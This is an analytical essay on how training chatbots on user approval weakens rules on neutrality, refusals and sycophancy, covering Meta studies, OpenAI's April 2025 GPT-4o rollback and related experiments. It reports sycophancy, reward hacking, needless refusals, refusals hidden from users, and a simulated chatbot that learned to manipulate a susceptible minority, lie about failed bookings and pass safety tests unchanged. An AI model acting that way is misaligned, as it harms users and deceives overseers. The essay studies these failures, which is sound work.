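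A drift towards users' moral opinions would be much harder to spot than the word "bye", which anyone can find with a simple search. Each answer could look reasonable by itself, and someone would have to compare the model's answers to Carol with its answers to Dennis. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this kind of agreement as another form of reward hacking. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user, and the chatbot learns to agree whether or not the answer is accurate. Han and colleagues relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading examples to find out what had changed, and they say that this does not scale. They say the task is even harder because the reward is "defined by users, not by researchers".

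### When users dislike a justified refusal

Han and colleagues also found that the heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, which they called an anti-safety bias. Users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. The researchers tried to filter these examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left most of the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

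This was a sensible engineering decision, because someone who wants help with a crime will dislike being refused, and a developer should not learn from that person's disappointment. But the word "bias" covers everyone who disliked a refusal, including anyone with a good argument that the rule behind it was too strict. The classifier cannot tell people with such an argument from people who wanted help with a crime, and once the safety reward is in place, nobody needs to make that distinction.

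A rule is also better protected from user ratings if it has a reward of its own. Meta's safety model learned from examples of harmful answers, and a chatbot that takes Carol's side on assisted dying isn't doing anything harmful in that sense. If a neutrality rule has no separate reward, there is much less to counteract users' dislike of neutral answers than their dislike of refusals. How well a rule survives complaints would then depend on whether an engineer had built a score for it, not on how strong the case for it is, which is an odd result for a developer to want.

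### Why a second Meta team kept thumbs out of the reward

Nie and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion while working on a different Meta product, the company's AI characters. They trained fifteen versions of the characters, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. They too trained classifiers on users' reactions, and in a small study the thumbs-up classifier's results largely matched those of their main reward model. Even so, they concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct optimization with reinforcement learning.

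One reason was that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead, so the classifier learned to prefer long answers over useful questions. Another was that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. This pattern explains Meta's goodbyes, and Nie and colleagues connect it to the sycophancy OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT.

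The classifiers also relied on shortcuts. The share of positive reactions varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict a thumbs-up by recognising the activity, without evaluating the answer. It also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation. In Ruth's case, the predicted reaction to a neutral answer might depend less on its neutrality than on her mood, since people who ask about dying parents are rarely happy.

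During training of the twelfth version of Meta's character model, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. For successful versions, that figure was usually between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it was only 43.7%. When Meta released the twelfth version in a live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, but the amount they used them fell by 2.9%. The team decided that the reward model should prefer future versions less than 65% of the time, and treated anything higher as a warning.

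Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers under written guidelines. The thumbs-up and continuation classifiers helped only with ranking. A model wrote several candidate answers to each prompt, the scores determined which was best, and the next version was trained to imitate the best ones.

### How different the two conclusions are

Han and colleagues concluded that developers can train directly on users' reactions if they choose the weights carefully, while Nie and colleagues concluded that they should not. They disagree partly because they measured success differently. Han's team trained on hearts and then counted hearts, so an increase shows that the method works but is weak evidence that the chatbot served people better. Nie's team judged its models by how much people used them, so it could find that a higher reward came with less use. Engagement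 is a questionable goal, but it gave Nie's team a separate check on the reward.

Nie and colleagues' caution seems better founded, although they state their conclusion more firmly than their evidence supports. Their study of the reaction classifiers was small, and they do not compare a model trained directly on thumbs ratings with one that used them only for ranking. The twelfth version is evidence about optimising too hard against any learned reward. Nie and colleagues say that how to use these signals well in reinforcement learning is an open question.

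The two projects' methods are also more alike than their conclusions. Han and colleagues had their chatbot imitate the best of four answers, which is a form of ranking. But they repeated this over roughly 10,000 steps, and on ordinary prompts they used only the heart classifier to choose the best answer. The characters project used users' reactions as one score among others, and the team rebuilt the set of examples once for each new version.

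The invented example shows why ranking changes a model more gradually. Suppose the combined score favours agreeing with Carol, and the developer picks the best of four answers from a model that agrees 10% of the time. An agreeing answer wins if at least one of the four agrees, which happens 34% of the time. The size of its score advantage makes no difference, and choosing the best of four can never make an answer more than four times as likely. The exponential formula has no such limit. But if the next version learns to imitate the winners and the developer repeats the process, agreement reaches 81%. A company that keeps releasing new versions this way can still end up with as much agreement as the exponential formula would produce, only more slowly.

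Ranking can also go wrong in a single step if the signal is bad. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) left an older Meta chatbot, BlenderBot, unchanged, but had it write 20 candidate replies and used a classifier to choose among them. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because a provoked user is likely to reply. When it predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5%.

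The joyful version is nicer to talk to, but Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious matters, such as a user's indignation about an injustice. Ruth's question is one of those matters. When developers choose whether to train on hearts, thumbs or continued conversation, they are choosing what sort of chatbot they will get, and this can shape its answers on moral questions as much as a written rule does.

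Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared ranking with direct training more closely. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They predicted 39 things about what a user would do next, such as gain an insight, complain or come back within some number of days. Most of their comparisons used simulated users. When they trained the chatbot directly on a weighted combination of the predictions, its messages grew from 116 words to 253 with little added content, and the simulated users disengaged more often, even though disengagement lowered the reward. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers used about a seventeenth of the computing time and raised the predicted rate at which users would come back by a similar amount. This supports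 Nie and colleagues' point that a score that is safe for choosing among answers may not be safe to train on directly.

However, ranking isn't safe with every score. When Zhu and colleagues ranked answers only by whether the user would agree, they got 95% of the full combination's improvement in predicted return. Ranking by signals of a good relationship also made simulated users write shorter messages. These users showed less distress, which the researchers attributed to them disclosing less.

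Their remedy was to combine many signals, so that a gain on one could not hide a loss on another. This worked better than any single signal they tried, and in a live test, more users came back. The combination gives complaints about the chatbot a negative weight. If Ruth complained to a chatbot trained this way, the developer would have a reason to prefer answers that draw fewer complaints from people like her. An answer could do that by meeting her objection or by leaving her with nothing to say.

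## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, released it to everyone, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed many of its staff. The case is therefore an unusually well-documented example of how users' approval can help move a chatbot away from one of its developer's rules.

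### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

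OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives along with a user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users were fully back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

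The change to the prompt was quick but could have only a limited effect. As the newsletter Interconnects pointed out, OpenAI had released new model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An instruction not to flatter people does not change those weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes system prompts as easy to modify but less effective than further training.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic.

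The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so attributing these cases to it would be a mistake. People also disagree about how far the chatbot caused any of them.

### The extra reward for thumbs

In its second post, published on 2 May, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. For user feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

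Giving any weight to a new signal reduces the share of the old ones, but OpenAI did not disclose the weights or explain what its primary signal measured. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how much difference the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made.

OpenAI called its explanation of what caused the sycophancy an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

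Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the first of OpenAI's two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The explanation may well be right, but OpenAI has not published the obvious test, which is to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the results.

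Users' approval had shaped GPT-4o before April. The first post describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported a second source of approval in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which the blogger Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on which ones users preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

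Early versions trained heavily in this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Engineers therefore kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

If the Journal's sources are right, the April update probably strengthened an existing tendency. That would help explain why GG, which came before the update, was also sycophantic.

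### The approval that decided the launch

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their reactions with those of people using the old one. Four employees told the Times that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

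HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. In the team's view, it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH despite the team's concerns.

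OpenAI's account is a little different. The company agrees that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and says that launching it because users in the A/B test had liked it was "the wrong call". But it says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The two accounts may be compatible, since staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. The difference matters because a manager can more easily dismiss a feeling that something is off than a warning that the model is breaking a particular rule.

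No quantitative results supported the testers' view. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launches, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that users would like. If training on users' approval pushed the model towards flattery, flattery would also raise the test result. Meta's researchers had the same difficulty when they used heart reactions from users both to train a chatbot and to evaluate it.

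In fairness, the managers were weighing several good results against some unease, and a company that held back every update somebody disliked would rarely release anything. But the testers were complaining about something the A/B test could not measure, so its good result did not address their complaint.

### Complaints in words

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that by the weekend people had noticed ChatGPT's excessive and often inappropriate praise. The article includes a post calling GPT-4o the most misaligned model anyone had released. In an example from the Times, a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

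Unlike a thumbs-down, these complaints included a reason. Someone who posts the café answer and calls it flattery has explained what is wrong with it, and anyone at OpenAI can read the answer and decide whether they agree.

The complaints came before the rollback and probably contributed to it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", and Altman publicly promised fixes. But the company was also watching usage and other internal signals that weekend, and it has not said which of these persuaded it. Thumbs-down ratings may also have played a part.

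The public's loud complaints about the model are odd because test users had liked it. One explanation is that the people who complained were a vocal minority. Another is that flattery is easier to recognise when users can compare conversations, and a person in an A/B test sees only their own. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant may believe it, or at least enjoy it, until they go online and find that ChatGPT has told other people the same thing.

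Some users did want the warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, scores of people complained about the colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers before OpenAI retired it in 2026. In a public question-and-answer session, one user told him to take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o as "a measure of success". Even when users put their complaints into words, then, a company still has to choose between conflicting ones.

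### A rule that nobody decided to change

The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, which says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" and, as Fortune noted, applies to both subjective and objective questions. In April, ChatGPT's behaviour moved away from this rule, although the wording stayed the same. The managers who approved HH were deciding whether to release an update, and there is no sign that anyone proposed dropping the rule or thought that the release would amount to dropping it.

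The update is a real example of what happened to the invented neutrality rule when its developer put more weight on approval. OpenAI's reward signals did not keep the model following the rule against sycophancy, and the company had no test to show that the model had stopped following it.

The example has limits because nobody had to object to the rule against flattery for the model to start breaking it. People who pressed thumbs-up on a flattering answer were in much the same position as Carol. If asked, they might even have said that a chatbot shouldn't flatter people.

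Unlike those users, an invented user, Miriam, thinks the rule itself is wrong. She believes a chatbot should encourage lonely people even when a candid friend would not, because many of them have no friend to ask. A thumbs-up from her would have pushed the model toward the behaviour she wanted, but OpenAI would not have learned her reason for giving it. The April update gives no reason to think many users shared her view.

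People who posted examples of flattery were asking OpenAI to make the model do what the Model Spec already required, so their complaints were not objections to the rule either. To its credit, OpenAI agreed and responded within days. Complaints from many people about a rule that the company wanted to keep would be a harder test.

### Two remedies

OpenAI proposed different remedies in its two posts. In the first, it said it would change how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

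The idea behind the first remedy is sensible. Someone who enjoys being told their café will succeed may feel differently about that answer a year later, after the café has closed. That later opinion would count against flattery if OpenAI could collect it.

Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure, and a company will be tempted to use return visits instead. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether people get done what they came to do than about how long they spend in the app. But it also says that OpenAI looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH was a success by the daily measure, but some people return to a chatbot because it flatters them rather than because it helps them.

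The second remedy looks better suited to problems like sycophancy because it allows a well-reasoned objection to outweigh high scores. If a tester says that the model praises everything, colleagues can compare its answers with the Model Spec to decide whether the tester is right. This check could have stopped HH. The remedy depends on the testers' judgement, which OpenAI admits is partly a matter of taste, and on managers who are willing to delay a popular update.

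It also leaves the final decision to staff, though OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer for an "alpha" phase and comment on a model before launch. Both remedies are mainly ways to make a model follow the existing rules. Neither would require anyone to consider Miriam's argument that the rule against flattery is wrong.

### What OpenAI had done by late 2026

OpenAI's clearest technical response came with GPT-5 in August 2025. During training, the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores to reward it for following the rule against flattery. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

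These are OpenAI's own measurements. If OpenAI scored answers the same way in training and testing, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what the scoring method rewards. Even so, the drop is large, and complaints about GPT-5's coldness suggest that users noticed a real change.

There is less evidence about the promise to measure long-term satisfaction. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it described neither the change nor the measures. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

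OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He added that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena.

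Schechner and colleagues read this as a call to train more heavily on data that included one-click feedback. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Altman does not mention thumbs ratings in the words the Journal quotes, and his reference to LM Arena suggests he may have been thinking mainly of side-by-side comparisons. The memo is good evidence that users' approval still fed into training at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings did.

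OpenAI has since made behaviour a larger part of its testing. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It reports a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, includes simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, one of the problems OpenAI was researching before the April 2025 update but did not yet test for when that update launched.

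The safety section of the May card reports no results for sycophancy itself, and the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that went into ChatGPT on 6 August, lists none. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

The August card also shows how OpenAI handled another conflict between its tests. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI said it launched the new model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, and that it would investigate why the results differed.

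As in April 2025, a good result with real users outweighed a warning from another test. But this time OpenAI was looking for undesirable responses among real users, rather than only checking whether people liked the model. The launch is consistent with the company's promise to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, but it shows that a worse result on a behaviour test will not necessarily block one.

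It is unclear whether thumbs ratings are still part of the reward. OpenAI's terms allow this, but both 2026 system cards say only that the training data include information that users provide.

The cards describe one safer use of feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users have reported factual errors, removes identifying details, and gives the prompts from those conversations to a new model. A second model with web access checks the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant.

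Here users' complaints help OpenAI decide what to test, but their approval does not determine the score, so flattering them would not raise it. The method works because the checker can look up the facts, and it would be much harder to use for a complaint like Ruth's.

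## What training does with objections to refusals and other rules

If a company trains on Ruth's thumbs-down, the model may stop following the neutrality rule, although the rule's text stays the same. Or it may keep following the rule but phrase its answers more pleasantly, so that fewer people complain. It may learn to stay neutral with some users but not others. Or another part of the reward may outweigh the ratings, in which case nothing changes.

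Much of the evidence for these outcomes comes from refusals. A refusal is the clearest sign to a user that a model is following a rule, and researchers can count refusals more easily than neutral answers.

### How strongly people mark down refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). In each, a visitor asked a single question and chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy.

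Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and ordinary answers won 36%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

People who visit a website to compare chatbots are not typical users, and choosing between two answers is different from giving one a thumbs-down. But companies do train on choices between answers, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o.

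Users can also show disapproval of a refusal by leaving. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this in two large collections of real conversations. Because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what people did next. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise results, a refusal made people less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while GPT-4.1-mini showed almost none.

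The method assumes that nothing else about the nearly identical requests affected both the refusal and the user's next step. If that holds, a developer who rewards a model for keeping people chatting, as Meta's characters team did when ranking answers, may be penalising refusals even if nobody presses a feedback button. Whether people keep chatting is also a noisy signal. With GPT-3.5-turbo, they appeared slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes the apparent increase to persistent users retrying the refused request.

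Refusals for lack of knowledge are unpopular too. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) than with refusals. Training on users' ratings could therefore weaken a rule that a model should admit what it doesn't know, and few people would want that.

### When the rule gives way

Votes like those on Chatbot Arena can be turned into a reward. The usual method assumes that

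odds that answer A beats answer B = exp(reward of A − reward of B)

Ethical refusals won about 0.16 times as often as they lost. Leaving ties aside, their reward would be about 1.8 lower than that of competing responses, because exp(−1.8) is roughly 0.16. If a developer trained on this reward alone, with the drift penalty β set to 1, the training formula would multiply the odds of refusing by 0.16. A model that refused a request 90% of the time would then refuse it 59% of the time. With β at 0.5, which lets the model drift further, it would refuse about 19% of the time.

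This calculation is rough because it applies an average over thousands of different questions to a single request. Still, votes this lopsided could quickly weaken a rule if nothing else in the reward supported it. The closest real case is OpenAI's update of April 2025, when ChatGPT followed a written rule against flattery less closely.

Training could erode neutrality in the same way. If most people who ask about assisted dying support it, and the model can't tell who is asking, the model may get the most approval by always supporting it, so Dennis would get the same answer as Carol.

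Sometimes it is right for user ratings to erode a model's refusals. Pasch took the requests that had been refused on ethical grounds and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful content. It flagged nothing in 70% of them, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Someone who is refused a joke shouldn't have to explain their objection to the company. If enough of these users press thumbs-down and the model stops refusing, they have what they wanted. The written rule may never have called for those refusals, in which case the ratings have taught the model to follow it better.

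People dislike justified refusals almost as much as needless ones. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. In the same calculation, run separately for each group with β at 1, a refusal rate of 90% falls to 72% for flagged requests and 54% for unflagged ones. Training would remove needless refusals faster, but it would also remove many justified ones.

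*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that points the same way. In it, 480 people in the United States rated a total of 3,840 answers. Each participant read a request along with a harmless or malicious reason for making it, and rated the answer as if the reason were their own. They preferred full answers whatever the reason. The researchers could not check how well participants adopted the reasons they were given, but the result suggests that ratings alone are unlikely to separate good refusals from bad ones.

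A developer who wants to remove only the needless refusals therefore has to identify them before training on the ratings. The moderation tool can help, although it misses some harmful requests and flags some innocent ones. Deciding which refusals are needless is already part of a policy review, because the developer has to ask what the rule is for.

### When the rule stays and the wording changes

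A model can win back approval without granting more requests. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often, with a difference of 9 percentage points for each standard deviation in length. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request also did slightly better. However, length does not show whether the extra words contained a good reason.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* compared several ways of turning down a request. Participants found bare refusals the most frustrating and generally liked it when the chatbot redirected them to something else.

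Zheng and colleagues tested a subtler style they call partial compliance. The model gives general information on the subject, leaves out anything the user could act on, and does not mention that it is refusing. This lowered scores on measures such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with an explanation fell between the two.

Partial compliance can be useful, since people often need only general information. But it may appeal to users partly because they don't notice that the model has refused anything. The researchers write of "an illusion of compliance". A user who doesn't know that the model is holding something back because of a rule has no reason to object to the rule. A developer that trained on user satisfaction would have an incentive to replace refusals that state their reasons with refusals that nobody recognises. Complaints would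 fall, and the developer could easily conclude that people had come to accept the rule.

People's moral views may also shift with the wording. In the same experiment, how the chatbot responded strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the reason behind the request. A drop in complaints could therefore mean that politer wording, rather than any argument, had changed people's minds about a rule.

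Explaining refusals is a more honest way to improve them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports that when refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower than among people who saw no refusals. An explanation also gives users a specific reason they can dispute.

If the model acknowledged how hard the question is and how much it matters to Ruth before giving the same balanced answer, she might be less irritated and not click thumbs-down. If it also explained that people disagree about which questions are questions of rights, she would at least know the developer's reason for the rule. She could argue against that reason, but only to a chatbot, and even if the model conceded her point, the rule would be the same in her next conversation.

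### Whether people want a chatbot to agree with them

A model that gives a neutral answer still discusses the question, so the answer is not quite a refusal. Experiments on sycophancy are closer to Ruth's case because they compare answers that take the user's side with answers that don't.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe, and found some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this. More recent experiments have measured how much people like chatbots that do this.

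*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most want to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

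Other results suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) presented participants with answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering, in stories about conflicts at work and in private life. Neutral or affirmative answers were rated higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once the flattery became obvious. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the baseline chatbot scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, higher on both than either of two sycophantic versions. A version designed to be objective scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. It scored below both sycophantic versions on satisfaction and on respect, where it got 3.66 and the most sycophantic version got 4.47.

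Together, the experiments suggest that people dislike a chatbot that challenges them more consistently than they like one that gushes. Training on their approval would probably push a model away from disagreement and towards mild support. Even mild support would break a neutrality rule, and it would be harder to notice than praise for a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal café.

People mostly gave these ratings because a researcher asked for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses unprompted ratings from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations in which people might let Claude's judgement replace their own. At the safe end of their scale for moral questions, the AI offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement, which is close to the invented neutrality rule. Towards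 the other end, the user treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong.

Conversations that scored moderate or severe on this scale had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held in every subject area the researchers checked. It is probably the best available evidence that real users would give lower ratings to neutrality on moral questions, but each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more neutral one.

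Ratings fell well below average in conversations where people had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Users can correct a model through ratings if they recognise the harm and return to report it. But conversations where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

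### When the model learns whom to agree with

Carol and Dennis disagree about assisted dying, so a model can please both only if it can tell them apart and give each a different verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that people approve of 80% of answers that agree with them, 50% of neutral answers and 20% of answers that disagree with them. If half of users are like Carol and half are like Dennis, always taking Carol's side gets 50% approval, the same as staying neutral, while agreeing with each user gets 80%. If nine in ten users are like Carol, always taking her side gets 74%, which is still less than agreeing with each user.

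Training on approval therefore favours treating users differently whenever the conversation contains enough clues to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in a simulation how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it can learn from single answers marked good or bad. They then collected ratings of the new version and trained it again, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

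The simulated users talked to the chatbot in four kinds of situation. Some wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, in something like a therapy session. Some were unsure whether to try something harmful and asked for advice. Others wanted to book a trip but didn't see that the booking tool had failed. The rest asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans and to leave out the risks when it gave advice. It also told people that failed bookings had succeeded. Before training, it had often agreed with users on political questions; afterwards it agreed strongly with whatever they believed, however extreme, which is the result closest to the case of Carol and Dennis.

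In a test using the therapy sessions, the researchers had only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement and the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% and encourage them, while it advised everybody else properly. At first the users' descriptions hinted that these people were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

So few users can have such an effect because, in the formula for what training does, the probability of an answer depends on the rewards of the possible answers to that particular conversation, not on how many other people are having different conversations. If the model can recognise a small group, the good sense of the majority does little to protect that group.

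Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could have misled a developer. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and began talking people out of their trips.

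Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on these tests.

The study is a simulation in which AI models follow instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four situations is unrealistic. The trained models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but no later replication with real users seems to have appeared. The study shows that a model trained on approval can learn such a strategy when some users reward it, but not that any company's chatbot has learned one, particularly where approval is only a small part of the reward.

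A filter for harmful conversations would do less to protect a neutrality rule. A second model can flag encouragement of drug use as harmful, but it would not flag a thoughtful answer for or against assisted dying.

### When another reward cancels the ratings

Ratings may also have no visible effect if another score offsets them. At Meta, the heart classifier gave justified refusals low scores, which a separate safety reward countered. In the invented example of a neutrality rule with its own score, that score and users' approval cancelled out when approval had a weight of 0.4.

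*Who's in Charge?* includes a test on a production-sized system. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a person's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers that scored highest on a preference model (also called a reward model) trained towards Anthropic's usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection did not much change the share of harmful answers.

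Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had favoured such conversations, so something kept that preference from carrying over. The goal of honesty may have offset it, or the preference model's data may have contained little of it. The result is only partly reassuring, because a reward model that neither encourages nor discourages this behaviour does not protect a neutrality rule from any approval score that a developer adds later.

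Rewards can also conflict with users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues scored different styles of refusal using five public reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. The scorers often ranked partial compliance last, although participants had liked it best of the refusals. Several ranked flat refusals first when the request came with a malicious reason. A chatbot trained on such scores would keep refusing flatly regardless of what users thought.

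Developers often have good reason to want this, as Meta did with its safety reward, but it shuts out good arguments against a rule along with bad ones. Outsiders may conclude from the unchanged behaviour that the company considered the complaints and decided to keep the rule, when nobody has considered them.

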